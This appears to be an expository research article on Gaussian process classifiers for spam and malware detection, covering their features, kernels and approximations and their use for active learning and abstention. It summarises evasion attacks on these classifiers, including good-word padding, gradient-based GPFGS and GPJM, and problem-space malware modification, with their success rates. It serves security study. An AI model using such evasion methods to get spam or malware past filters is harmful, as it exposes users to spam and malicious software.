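# Gaussian process classifiers for spam and malware detection, and their robustness to evasion

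## How does a Gaussian process classifier judge a message or a file, and what is evasion?

A Gaussian process classifier is a statistical model that sorts inputs into classes. For each input, it returns the probability that the input belongs to a given class and a variance, which grows as the input moves away from the training examples. Williams and Barber (1998) described an early version in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, and security researchers later tried the model for filtering spam email and detecting malicious software, or malware.

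When a filter blocks their work, spammers and malware writers change it and try again, and the filter's designers respond in turn. Biggio and Roli describe one such exchange in *Wild Patterns*. Spammers misspelt words typical of spam and padded their messages with harmless ones. In 2005 they began to put the text inside an attached image, where text filters couldn't read it. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise.

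These moves are called *evasion attacks*. They change an input after training so that the classifier mislabels it, and the changed input is called an *adversarial example*. Researchers became interested in Gaussian processes because an altered message might lie far from the training data, and high variance could then reveal it. Only a few studies have tested this idea directly, and they rely heavily on one email dataset from 1999 and one collection of PDF files from 2012.

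### Turning a message or a file into numbers

A Gaussian process works on numbers, so each message or file must first become a *feature vector*, a fixed-length list of numbers. The choice of features determines what the classifier can respond to and what an attacker has to change.

*Spambase* (1999), a dataset in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) machine-learning repository, reduces each of 4,601 emails to 57 numbers. Forty-eight are word frequencies, each the percentage of words in the email that match a particular word, so a 200-word email that contains "remove" three times scores 1.5 for that word. Six are the frequencies of single characters, and the last three are the average, longest and total length of unbroken runs of capital letters. These features omit word order and any word outside the list of 48.

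Hewlett-Packard researchers took the legitimate mail in the dataset from their own work and personal correspondence, so the name "george" and the area code 650 are signs of legitimate mail. That suits a personal filter, as UCI notes, but a general one would need a much wider collection. *SPAM E-mail Database* (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 1999), the accompanying documentation, lists 1,813 spam messages, or 39.4% of the total, and gives about 7% as a typical error rate. A filter that must never block a legitimate message lets 20–25% of the spam through. The features differ greatly in scale, which will matter for any classifier that measures distances. The frequency of "remove" averages 0.11 and never exceeds 7.27, while the total of capital letters averages 283 and reaches 15,841.

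For malware, the usual test bed is a set of PDF documents. The detector in *Hidost* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2016) uses a document's internal structure rather than its text. A PDF is a tree of objects, and a path through the tree leads to each item of content. For example, `/Pages/Count` leads to the number of pages, and `/OpenAction/JS` leads to a script that runs when someone opens the document. Malicious files tend to contain paths like `/OpenAction/JS`. They often lack ordinary ones like `/Pages/Count` because their makers keep them small and do not bother to make them well formed. In the simplest encoding, each feature is 1 if the file contains a certain path and 0 if it does not.

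PDF software can invent names for parts of a document, so the number of possible paths is unlimited. Šrndić and Laskov found over 9 million distinct paths, two thirds of which each appeared in only one file. They merged paths with the same meaning and dropped those that were rare in the training data, which left about 1,237 features on average, compared with over 10,000 in the earlier version of the system. They also merged paths for security, because an attacker could otherwise hide a payload under an invented name that the detector had no feature for.

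In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) ran their Gaussian process experiments on a version of these data with 439,563 files, 92.5% of them benign, and 1,223 binary features. Two properties make the collection easier than real traffic. First, a detector that labelled every file benign would be right 92.5% of the time, so accuracy alone means little. Second, the hard cases are missing. Šrndić and Laskov labelled the files using VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many antivirus engines. They counted a file as malicious if at least five engines flagged it and as benign if none did, and discarded the rest.

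### Evasion, and what the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli distinguish evasion, which leaves the trained model unchanged, from *poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. They trace the first studies of evasion to work on spam filtering in 2004 and 2005, about ten years before similar findings on image recognition made adversarial examples widely known.

In one of those early studies, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked at spammers who add words typical of legitimate email to a message and leave the sales pitch unchanged. The two filters they targeted, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, learn in different ways, but both give each word a positive or negative weight, add up the weights, and label the message spam if the total is above a threshold. A spammer can therefore get any pitch past them by adding enough words with negative weights.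 The filters were trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled.

An attacker with no access to the filter had to guess which words to add. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because spammers had already been padding their messages with them and the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Words common in ordinary prose but rare in spam worked much better. With the best source of such words, adding 112 of them would get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and adding 149 would get half past maximum entropy. An attacker who could send test messages and see the verdicts needed only 29 and 9 words respectively, but had to send more than 60,000 test messages. A search that used 3,000 to 4,300 test messages found attacks that needed 59 and 20 words. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on unaltered mail but more fragile under this kind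 of attack, because it had learned some very large weights.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Attacks that used test messages cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and more than 99%. After retraining on attacked messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. The experiment was preliminary, though, and its simulated spammer kept using the same word list. A spammer who can find new words faster than the filter can retrain would presumably evade it again.

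The result of an attack depends a good deal on how much the attacker knows, and the literature distinguishes a few standard cases. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the fitted parameters. Few real spammers know this much, but Biggio and Roli recommend the case as a worst-case test. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the answers, as in the experiments with test messages above. In a *transfer* attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, crafts an input that fools it, and then tries that input on the real target.

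Even a black-box attacker needs at least a rough idea of the features the detector uses. Biggio and Roli point out, for example, that inserting code that never runs into a malicious program achieves nothing against a detector that watches what programs do when they run. An attacker may also know about the defence. An *adaptive* attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it has to pass, such as a rule that sets aside any message with a high variance. A defence has not been seriously tested until it has been tested against adaptive attacks.

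### Measuring a change

Researchers usually look for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, and they commonly measure its size in one of three ways. Suppose an attacker raises one Spambase feature by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the other 55 alone. The *L0* size of the change is the number of features altered, here 2. The *L2* size is the straight-line distance between the old and new feature vectors, here √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The *L-infinity* size is the largest change to any single feature, here 0.4.

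On the binary PDF features, L0 and L2 depend only on how many features change, and L-infinity is 1 however many change. Switching nine features, for example, gives an L0 of 9, an L2 of 3 and an L-infinity of 1. Much of this vocabulary comes from work on images, where a small change is one that a person would not notice. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, argue that the choice of measure should also reflect what an attacker can do. They prefer L0, reasoning that a real attacker probably controls only some of the inputs to a spam filter but can change those as much as they like. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) and other work on Gaussian processes use L2, so their results cannot be compared directly with results under L0.

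All three measures apply to feature vectors, but an attacker has to send a real email or file. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects, such as emails, PDFs and programs, the *problem space*, and the set of vectors the *feature space*. A feature mapping φ takes each object z to its vector x = φ(z). An attack in feature space looks for a change δ such that the classifier gives x + δ the label the attacker wants, within the limits the researcher sets on δ. To use the result, an attacker must then find a real object z′ with φ(z′) equal or close to x + δ.

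For images this is easy, because the features are the pixels. For text and software it usually is not, because φ cannot be inverted. In Spambase, for example, reordering an email's words leaves its word frequencies the same, so many messages share one set of values. Conversely, no message can have a longest run of capitals that exceeds its total number of capitals, but an attack that adjusts each feature separately could easily produce a vector with such values. Changing a message to alter one feature can also alter others. If the spammer with the 200-word email adds 100 harmless words, the score for "remove" falls from 1.5 to 1.0 even though the spammer has not touched that word, and the scores for all the other words already in the message fall too. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features.

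They also list the constraints that a real attack has to meet. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, for example by adding material to a file when removing it would break something. The object must keep its function, so that spam still advertises and malware still runs. It must also look plausible to a person who inspects it and survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of dead code. An attack on feature vectors alone may ignore these constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years. About 40 of them focused on malware, and many of those studied only changes to feature vectors.

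Feature-space results may exaggerate the danger when the altered vector matches no working file. They can also understate it, because a malware writer has no particular reason to keep the change small. Pierazzi and colleagues modified real Android apps, using a dataset of about 170,000, and evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, taking minutes per app. Having to turn a vector back into a file slows an attacker down but does not prevent evasion.

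### Building the classifier

In a Gaussian process (GP) classifier, every possible input x has a hidden score f(x). Researchers call f the *latent function*. A large positive score means that the input is very probably spam, and a large negative score means that it is very probably legitimate. The training data contain only inputs and their labels, not their scores. The label is +1 for spam or malware and −1 for legitimate inputs.

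The model's **prior**, its assumption about the scoring function before it takes the labels into account, is a *Gaussian process* with mean zero. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Because the mean is zero, spam and legitimate mail start out equally probable for every input.

**The kernel.** What remains is to specify how the scores at different inputs relate to each other. A function k(x, x′), the *kernel*, gives the covariance between the scores at x and x′. The security studies mostly use the RBF kernel (for "radial basis function"), which also goes by the name exponentiated quadratic:

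k(x, x′) = v · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, v is the variance of the score before training, and ℓ is the *lengthscale*. Inputs close together have nearly the same score. The correlation between two inputs' scores is 0.61 at a distance of one lengthscale, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three, so a training example has almost no influence beyond three lengthscales.

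The kernel depends on distance, so the scale of the features matters. With raw Spambase vectors, the total number of capital letters would affect the distance more than all the word frequencies combined. Smith and colleagues avoid this problem by using features that run from 0 to 1. In the PDF data, the squared distance between two files is the number of structural paths on which they differ.

The lengthscale ℓ controls how far the model generalises. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) describes the two extremes. As ℓ shrinks towards zero, every input becomes unrelated to every other, and the labels give the model no information about new inputs. As ℓ grows without limit, all inputs look alike and the score becomes constant. A value too small for the data leads to overfitting, and one too large leads to underfitting. Practitioners commonly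 choose ℓ and v to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels under the model.

**Latent mean and latent variance.** Suppose for a moment that the training scores were known, and that they were equal to the labels. Collect the n labels in a vector y, and the covariances between all pairs of training inputs in an n × n matrix K. For a new input x, let k be the list of its covariances with the training inputs. The standard rules for normal distributions then give the score at x a normal distribution of its own, with

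mean μ(x) = kᵀ K⁻¹ y

variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

The mean is a weighted sum of kernels, one centred on each training example. Each example raises or lowers the score of nearby inputs, and its effect fades with distance. In the filters from the good-word experiments, by contrast, a word has the same weight in every message.

The variance at x is its prior value, k(x, x) = v, minus the part that the training data account for. Close to training examples, almost none of it remains. Far from all of them, k between x and each example is nearly zero, so almost all of the prior variance remains. The labels y do not appear in the formula, so in this simplified setting the variance measures only how well the training inputs cover the neighbourhood of x, not whether nearby examples have the same label.

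The size of the matrix K also explains why GP experiments tend to be small. For the full PDF collection, K would be 439,563 by 439,563, with about 193 billion entries, and the formulas require inverting it. Grosse and colleagues optimised their classifier on only 750 samples.

**From score to probability.** A *link function* squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) is one choice. Another is the probit Φ(f), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below f. The two behave similarly around zero. Since the score at a new input is itself uncertain, the classifier averages the link over the whole distribution of scores. With the probit, as Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, show, the average has a closed form:

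probability of spam = Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) )

A larger variance shrinks the fraction towards zero and moves the probability towards one half. It never changes the label, because the fraction always has the same sign as the mean μ. To change the label, an attacker has to move μ across zero.

**Why the exact answer is out of reach.** The step that assumed known scores was a convenience. A label reveals which side of zero a score probably lies on, and little about its size. Bayes' rule combines the normal prior with one probit factor for each training example:

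p(f | data) ∝ N(f | 0, K) · Φ(y₁f₁) · Φ(y₂f₂) · … · Φ(yₙfₙ)

Each factor gives less weight to the half of the space in which a score disagrees with its label. The resulting distribution is lopsided and no longer normal. Making predictions from it requires an integral with one dimension per training example, which has no closed form. Random sampling can get arbitrarily close to the true answer but is slow, so practical systems approximate the lopsided distribution with a normal one. Predictions then use formulas like those above, with an estimated mean for the training scores in place of y and an adjusted variance.

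The *Laplace approximation* finds the peak of the exact distribution iteratively, then fits a normal distribution whose centre and curvature match that peak. *Expectation propagation* (EP) replaces each label's probit factor with a normal-shaped stand-in. It removes one stand-in, restores the exact factor, and computes the resulting mean and variance of the score. It then adjusts the stand-in to reproduce that mean and variance, and cycles through all the examples until the values settle.

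Kuss and Rasmussen illustrate the difference with a single score whose prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and a single label of +1. The exact distribution peaks at about 1.9, but its long right tail puts its mean at 3.9, and only 6% of its probability lies below zero. The Laplace approximation is centred on the peak and puts 21% below zero. EP matches the mean and variance exactly here and puts about 10% below zero. The gap widens with many training examples, because the peak stays near the origin while most of the probability lies further out. Kuss and Rasmussen conclude that Laplace systematically underestimates the size of the scores and gives overly cautious predictions. Nickisch and Rasmussen reached a similar conclusion three years later in a wider comparison, where EP was almost always the best choice unless computing time was very short.

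Grosse and colleagues, in their 2017 experiments, and Smith and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, while Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues tried both methods in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2020). When a Laplace-based filter gives an altered message a middling probability, that may be partly due to the approximation rather than the message.

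### One feature, worked through

A filter with one feature and two training messages shows how the two outputs can diverge. The legitimate message is at x = 0 with label −1, and the spam message is at x = 1 with label +1. The lengthscale and prior variance are both 1. The filter treats the labels as exact scores and passes the result through the probit.

The two training messages are one lengthscale apart, so their covariance is e^(−1/2) = 0.607. Inverting the 2 × 2 matrix K and multiplying by the labels gives weights of −2.54 for the legitimate message and +2.54 for the spam. The latent mean at any x is then 2.54 · [k(x, 1) − k(x, 0)]. At x = 2, for example, the spam is one unit away and the legitimate message is two, so the mean is 2.54 × (0.607 − 0.135) = 1.20. The variance formula gives 0.55 at the same point, so the spam probability is Φ(1.20 / √1.55) = 0.83. Ignoring the variance would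 give Φ(1.20) = 0.88.

| Position of the new message | Latent mean | Latent variance | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the legitimate training message) | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | −0.65 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 1 (the spam training message) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The messages at 0.5 and at 6 both get a spam probability of one half, but for different reasons. The message at 0.5 lies midway between two known examples with opposite labels. The variance there is 0.03, so there is little doubt that the score is close to zero and the message is a borderline case. At 6, both training messages are too far away to have any influence, so the mean and variance are at their prior values of 0 and 1. The probability alone does not distinguish these two situations.

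The security literature therefore treats confidence and uncertainty as separate outputs. *Confidence* is the predicted class probability, and *uncertainty* is the latent variance or a comparable measure of spread. Uncertainty can rise while confidence barely changes. In the row for x = 2, the spam probability is almost the same as at the spam training message, but the variance has risen from zero to more than half of its maximum. The mean rises above 1 because the curve climbs between the two training points and keeps climbing for a while before it falls.

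Treating labels as exact scores makes the example's results tidier than a real classifier's would be. With the Laplace approximation on the same two messages, the estimated score at the spam example is 0.25 instead of 1, because a single label is weak evidence about the size of a score. The spam probability at x = 2 drops from 0.83 to 0.59. The variance becomes 0.53 at x = 0.5 and is still 1 at x = 6. The borderline message still has a lower variance than the remote one, but the gap is much smaller, so a threshold on the variance would have less room to separate them.

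Suppose a spammer alters the message at 1. Padding that moves it to 6 lowers the spam probability to one half and raises the variance to its maximum, so a filter that sets aside high-variance messages would stop it. A rewrite that moves it to 0.2 lowers the spam probability to 0.26, so the classifier labels it legitimate. In the simplified version of the classifier, the variance there is 0.01, so a variance check would let the message through. With one feature, the spammer can change the verdict only by moving the message towards the legitimate example. Spambase has 57 features and the PDF data has 1,223, which an attacker can change in many combinations.

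## Why were Gaussian processes proposed for spam and malware detection?

Several researchers proposed Gaussian processes for these tasks because filters learn from examples that people have to label, and those examples go out of date. This is a more routine problem than an attacker probing one particular filter. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) explain in *ADAPT* that malware classifiers lose accuracy as malicious programs change, and that keeping them accurate takes frequent updates that depend on costly labels. Researchers call this change in malicious programs *concept drift*. It is a form of *dataset shift*, a difference between training data and later data that arises without an attack on the particular model.

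If a filter also measures its own uncertainty, its operators can send the most uncertain inputs to a person for labelling and retrain the filter on those labels (*active learning*), or withhold a verdict on those inputs and pass them to another check (*abstention*). *Aurora* (2025), a study of Android malware classifiers, lists the same two responses to drift.

Grosse and colleagues considered attacks from the start and expected high predictive variance to reveal altered inputs. Their experiments only partly supported this.

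An ordinary neural network has no counterpart to the latent variance. To compare the uncertainty of GPs and neural networks, Kolicic, Caron and colleagues (2024) had to construct a variance for the networks in *Inherently Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Models for Online Learning in Cyber-Security Problems*. They used p(1 − p), which depends only on the predicted probability p. In the one-feature example above, the borderline message at 0.5 and the remote message at 6 would both get 0.25, although their latent variances are 0.03 and 1.

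### Asking for labels: image spam

The first of these uses was detecting spam whose text is inside an image. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2008) describe in *Image Spam Hunter* how spammers changed the colours, backgrounds and fonts, rotated the picture, or added stray marks, so no two copies matched exactly. A detector trained on a fixed set of labelled images would need new labels each time the designs changed.

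Gao and Choudhary (2009), in *Active Learning Image Spam Hunter*, therefore built two detectors that choose which images the user should label. One used a GP classifier and the other a *support vector machine* (SVM), which separates the two classes with the boundary that has the widest margin. An SVM can use the same kernels as a GP, but it returns a score without a variance.

The variance can change which examples are worth a label. Lawrence, Platt and Jordan, in *Extensions of the Informative Vector Machine*, value a training example by how much it reduces the entropy of the model's scores, a standard measure of overall uncertainty, and they note that other researchers have used such measures for active learning. If a new label counts as a measurement of the score with noise variance s², the reduction is

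½ ln(1 + σ²/s²)

With s² = 1, a label for the message at 0.5 would reduce the entropy by 0.015, and a label for the message at 6 would reduce it by 0.35, about 23 times as much. An SVM with the same kernel would give both messages a score of zero, so it could not rank them. A weakness of the rule is that a very remote message may be a one-off, and its label would then help classify few other messages.

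Gao and Choudhary report that their active learners quickly detected more than 99% of image spam while flagging fewer than 0.5% of legitimate images, after the user had labelled only a few images. They report this result for both approaches together, so it isn't evidence that the GP did better than the SVM. *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track* (2007) had already shown that an SVM could come close to the performance of a fully supervised filter with a small fraction of the labels.

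In a follow-up, *A Comprehensive Approach to Image Spam Detection*, Gao, Choudhary and Hua put the active learner on the user's computer, behind a mail server that groups similar spam images and helps to trace their source. They tested the system on image spam from their own department's mail server. The senders were presumably trying to get past filters in general, so the test provides little evidence of how the system would perform against a spammer who knows that the filter will query or block unfamiliar images.

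### Labelling the parts of a malicious program

Anderson, Storlie and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Reverse Engineering with Machine Learning Techniques*, used a GP to help analysts understand programs they already suspected. The researchers worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the concern was malware written for a specific target. A reverse engineer who receives such a program must work out what each of its hundreds or thousands of subroutines does, which can take from several hours to several weeks. The classifier gives each subroutine a probability for each of six functions, which provides the engineer with an initial overview of the program.

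The dataset contained only 201 subroutines from 32 programs, each of which was benign or belonged to one of two malware families. Seventy of the subroutines handled network traffic, 44 read or wrote files, 42 managed processes and threads, 21 dealt with the graphical interface, 18 used the Windows registry, and 6 carried out exploits.

Each subroutine had four numerical descriptions. For the first, Anderson and colleagues sorted machine instructions into 86 types and recorded how often each type followed each other type. The second counted calls to 22 system libraries, some of which are informative because of what they contain. One library, for example, contains only network functions. Many subroutines make no such calls, so the last two descriptions counted the library calls made by neighbouring subroutines, with one description for each direction of the link. The kernel then combined the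 similarities between subroutines across the four descriptions. One attraction of kernel methods for malware is that they can compare objects that do not naturally form a single list of numbers.

Both a GP and an SVM used these similarities. The GP converts its latent scores for the six classes directly into probabilities that add up to one. The SVM separates each class from all the others, and a further step turns its scores into probabilities.

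Anderson and colleagues' best-known result is an accuracy of 98.51%, or 198 of the 201 subroutines. Their conclusion gives this figure for the project as a whole and doesn't attribute it to either model, so it should not be quoted as the GP's accuracy. A classifier could also get this score while missing half of the exploits, the rarest class, if it classified every other subroutine correctly. The malicious subroutines came from only two families, and the researchers claim high accuracy only for "pure" subroutines that do one thing. They regarded the results as promising but initial, which seems right.

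### Abstaining when malware changes

The most direct proposal for abstention is Vurukuti's (2024) master's thesis at Washington State University, *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Learning Techniques for Sustainable Malware Detection*. Vurukuti added GPs to Android malware detectors so that the apps with the most uncertain predictions were left unclassified. Vurukuti tested the method on two different kinds of mobile malware dataset and reports that it was significantly more accurate than traditional methods and adapted better as malware changed.

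No journal or conference version of the thesis seems to have appeared, and other groups do not seem to have repeated the work. The thesis also studies drift, where malware changes over time whether or not anyone is attacking this detector. A high variance may well expose a new kind of malware, because its author has no particular reason to keep it similar to old benign apps, but an attacker who knows about the variance check does have a reason. Comparisons with a detector that must classify every app also have to account for the apps this one sets aside, because removing the hardest cases tends to raise accuracy on the rest, and someone still has to deal with the apps removed.

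Kolicic and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, wanted analysts to see the reasons for an alert as well as its uncertainty. They used an *additive* GP, whose kernel is a sum of separate kernels, one for each feature:

k(x, x′) = k₀ + k₁(x₁, x₁′) + k₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + kₚ(xₚ, xₚ′)

The latent score is then a constant plus one curve for each feature. An analyst can plot each curve to see how much that feature contributed to the alert, and the GP gives a variance for every curve. Kolicic and colleagues say that nobody had applied additive GPs to cyber-security before.

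The same additive structure could make evasion easier. Each feature contributes the same amount whatever the other features are, as in the word-weight filters that Lowd and Meek defeated with padding. If the training data cover each feature's values well, an additive GP can also give a fairly low variance to a file that combines those values in a way no training file does. An ordinary RBF kernel would give that file a higher variance because it is far from the training files. These points follow from the formula and not from experiments, since Kolicic and colleagues did not set out to study evasion.

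### Accuracy without an attacker

A detector also has to work on ordinary inputs. Grosse and colleagues trained several classifiers on Hidost, the PDF collection, and on Spambase, and measured their accuracy before any attack. They held back 5% of the PDF files and 30% of the emails for testing, or roughly 21,980 files and 1,380 emails. The error counts below are calculated from those sizes and are approximate.

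| Classifier | Hidost accuracy | Errors | Spambase accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 99.2% | 176 | 92.7% | 101 |
| Neural network | 99.7% | 66 | 94.2% | 80 |
| Linear SVM | 99.9% | 22 | 90.1% | 137 |
| Labelling everything benign | 92.5% | 1,650 | 60.6% | 544 |

The last row shows how much the PDF collection inflates every model's accuracy, since real detectors differ only in the last few percentage points. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed malware from false alarms. Only about 1,650 of the test files are malicious, so if all the errors behind the GP's 99.2% accuracy were missed malware, it would have missed about 11% of the malicious files, compared with 4% for the neural network and just over 1% for the linear SVM. If they were all false alarms, the GP would have flagged fewer than 1% of benign files.

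On Spambase, the GP's error rate was close to the 7% or so listed as typical in the dataset's documentation. The GP misclassified about 21 more emails than the neural network on one random split, a small enough gap that another split could change it noticeably. An SVM with an RBF kernel reached only 80.1% accuracy, which Grosse and colleagues considered too low to include it in the attack experiments. They had set the SVM's kernel width by a simple rule based on the number of features, but fitted the GP's lengthscale to the data. This probably explains much of the difference. A practical advantage of GPs is that the kernel can be tuned using the marginal likelihood, without a separate search.

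A GP was competitive on both datasets but was not the most accurate model on either. The reason to use one is the variance it gives with each prediction.

### The cost of training

The time needed to invert the matrix K grows with the cube of the number of training examples N, so doubling N makes the inversion take eight times as long. Storage grows with the square of N. Tuning the kernel requires many inversions because, as Lawrence and colleagues explain, every step needs a new inverse.

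With 750 examples, the matrix K has 562,500 entries and takes up about 4.5 megabytes at eight bytes each. With the 95% of Hidost that Grosse and colleagues set aside for training, it would take up 1.4 terabytes. If inverting K took one second with 750 examples, the same method would take about five and a half years with the larger matrix. This is why later studies of GPs under attack trained on only 500 to 750 examples. The limit is old. Neal (1997), in *Monte Carlo Implementation of Gaussian Process Models for Bayesian Regression and Classification*, judged that computers of the day could already handle a thousand examples or more.

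A small training set affects the variance as well as the accuracy. A random draw of 750 Hidost files would contain only about 56 malicious ones. The variance for a new file depends on its distance from those 750 files, so it may be high even when the unused part of the collection contains hundreds of similar files. High variance in these experiments can therefore result from the small sample, and a model trained on more data might assign the same file a lower variance.

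*Sparse approximations* make larger training sets possible. The *informative vector machine*, the method that Lawrence and colleagues extend, repeatedly adds the training example that most reduces the entropy and stops after d examples. Training time then grows with d²N instead of N³, and storage with dN instead of N². For the Hidost training files and d = 750, the method cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 310,000 and the storage to 2.5 gigabytes.

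Other methods summarise the data with M *inducing points*, which need not be actual training examples. The computer can adjust their positions during training. Let A be the N × M matrix of covariances between the training examples and the inducing points, and B the M × M matrix of covariances among the inducing points themselves. The approximation replaces K with

K ≈ A B⁻¹ Aᵀ

The largest matrix to invert is now M × M, which is easy if M is a few hundred, even when N is in the hundreds of thousands. But the model's predictions then depend on the training data only through the inducing points. If no inducing points represent a small group of unusual but legitimate messages, new messages of that kind can get a high variance even though the training set contained examples.

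Kolicic and colleagues prefer a simpler method for a detector that retrains continually. They object that finding new inducing points at every update takes time, and that the points may not reflect the latest data. Their detector retrains on a *rolling buffer* of the most recent batches and a random selection of older ones. In one comparison, they set the buffer at 20% of the data. The buffer limits N, although the computation still grows with the cube of the buffer's size.

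### Use in practice

There is no public evidence that any spam or malware filter in everyday use relies on a GP, but it is hard to be sure because the companies that run the largest filters disclose little. *Profiler* (2022), a study of phishing emails, calls the detection models of large email services a black box. Google, for example, has said that it uses machine learning and blocks spam and phishing with 99.9% accuracy, but this does not identify the type of model. Kolicic and colleagues suggest that poor scaling is perhaps the main reason industry has not adopted additive GPs.

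Recent GP detectors for spam or malware are hard to find even in research. The nearest example from 2025 is *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Ma and colleagues), which looks for cyberattacks on automated robots. More often, a GP now forms the last layer of a neural network. In *Towards Trustworthy Web Attack Detection* (2024), a network turns text into a feature vector, which is the input to a GP with inducing points. This reduces the computation needed and avoids the difficulty that standard kernels have with raw text. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) rates a related design, which approximates the GP with random features, among the strongest methods that need only a single model.

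Malware researchers have kept the two original ideas but mostly estimate uncertainty without GPs. One system that *Aurora* describes measures how far a program lies from the centre of the nearest known class, which is conceptually similar to the latent variance but takes much less computation. According to *DRMD*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, modern malware detection combines a classifier with monthly active learning and a rule for rejecting doubtful cases. Its detector uses reinforcement learning to decide when to hand a program to an analyst. Chris Hicks and Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote *DRMD*, had also worked on the additive GP.

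## Does the classifier become less certain when an attacker changes features?

An attacker who changes features produces combinations that are rare or absent in the training data. The altered input should therefore lie further from the training examples than an ordinary input does, which should raise its latent variance and could expose the attacker. Grosse and colleagues tested this idea on spam and malware in a 2017 paper. They later withdrew the paper after finding that a modified attack could keep confidence high and uncertainty low, but it is still the most detailed test of the idea on spam and malware.

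The belief also appears outside work on Gaussian processes. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a standard detector for image classifiers that measures how far an input lies from the centre of each class, relative to that class's spread. The detector relies on the assumption that attacks typically push inputs away from natural data.

With an RBF kernel, the step from distance to variance is exact. Suppose the nearest training example is a distance d away and the model treats its score as known. The variance is then at most

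v · (1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

which is 1% of the prior variance v at a tenth of a lengthscale, 22% at half a lengthscale and 63% at one. Further training examples can only lower it. The weak point is the earlier step, from altering an input to moving it away from the data. A change takes a message away from where it started, but it may also take it closer to legitimate messages that the classifier already knows.

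### Two attacks that follow the slope of the score

Grosse and colleagues designed two attacks that try to push the latent mean across zero by following its slope. In the simplified classifier above, the mean is a sum of kernels with weights α = K⁻¹y:

μ(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

The weights do not depend on x, so only the kernels contribute to the slope. For the RBF kernel, the chain rule gives the slope along feature j as

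∂k(x, xᵢ)/∂xⱼ = k(x, xᵢ) · (xᵢⱼ − xⱼ)/ℓ²

where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in training example i. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

∂μ/∂xⱼ = (1/ℓ²) · Σᵢ αᵢ · k(x, xᵢ) · (xᵢⱼ − xⱼ)

Moving towards an example with a positive weight raises the score, and moving towards one with a negative weight lowers it.

**GPFGS** changes every feature at once, by the same amount ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇μ(x))

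This raises the score, so a spammer who wants a lower one subtracts the step instead. The name comes from the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which attacks neural networks in the same way. **GPJM** changes one feature at a time, like an earlier attack on neural networks called JSMA. It finds the feature with the steepest slope, pushes it to an extreme value, recomputes the slopes and repeats, never changing the same feature twice. It stops when the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of changed features. Neither attack takes the variance into account.

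A one-step attack can fail against the one-feature filter from earlier. For a message at x = 2, the spam example at 1 contributes 2.54 × 0.607 × (1 − 2) = −1.54 to the slope of the score, and the legitimate example at 0 contributes −2.54 × 0.135 × (0 − 2) = 0.69. The total is −0.85, so the score falls as x increases, and the attack increases x. A step of 1 takes the message to x = 3, where the mean is 0.32 and the variance is 0.97. The filter still labels it spam, and the variance has risen from 0.55 to nearly its maximum, which exposes the attack. A longer step would also fail, because the mean stays above zero for all larger x.

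From the spam training message at 1, the slope is +1.54, so the same attack moves the message left. A step of 0.8 takes it to 0.2, where it got past both the filter and a variance check in the earlier example. A step of 2 overshoots to −1, where the label is also legitimate but the variance is 0.55. The variance after an attack therefore depends on the starting point and the step size, and it can be high when the attack fails and low when it succeeds. Misleading slopes also occur in real classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) describes adversarial examples that GPFGS missed because the slope pointed away from the boundary.

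### How often the attacks changed the label

Grosse and colleagues used Spambase, Hidost, and two datasets made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One MNIST classifier separated ones from nines, and the other separated threes from eights.

In the white-box tests, GPJM changed the GP's label for 71% of the Spambase emails, 23% of the Hidost PDF files, 31% of the threes and eights, and all of the ones and nines. Successful attacks changed an average of about 4 of the 57 features (6.9%) on Spambase and 25 of the 1,223 features (2.0%) on Hidost. JSMA attacks on a neural network succeeded more often, on every email and over 99% of the PDF files, and changed fewer features, about 2 per email and 8 per PDF file.

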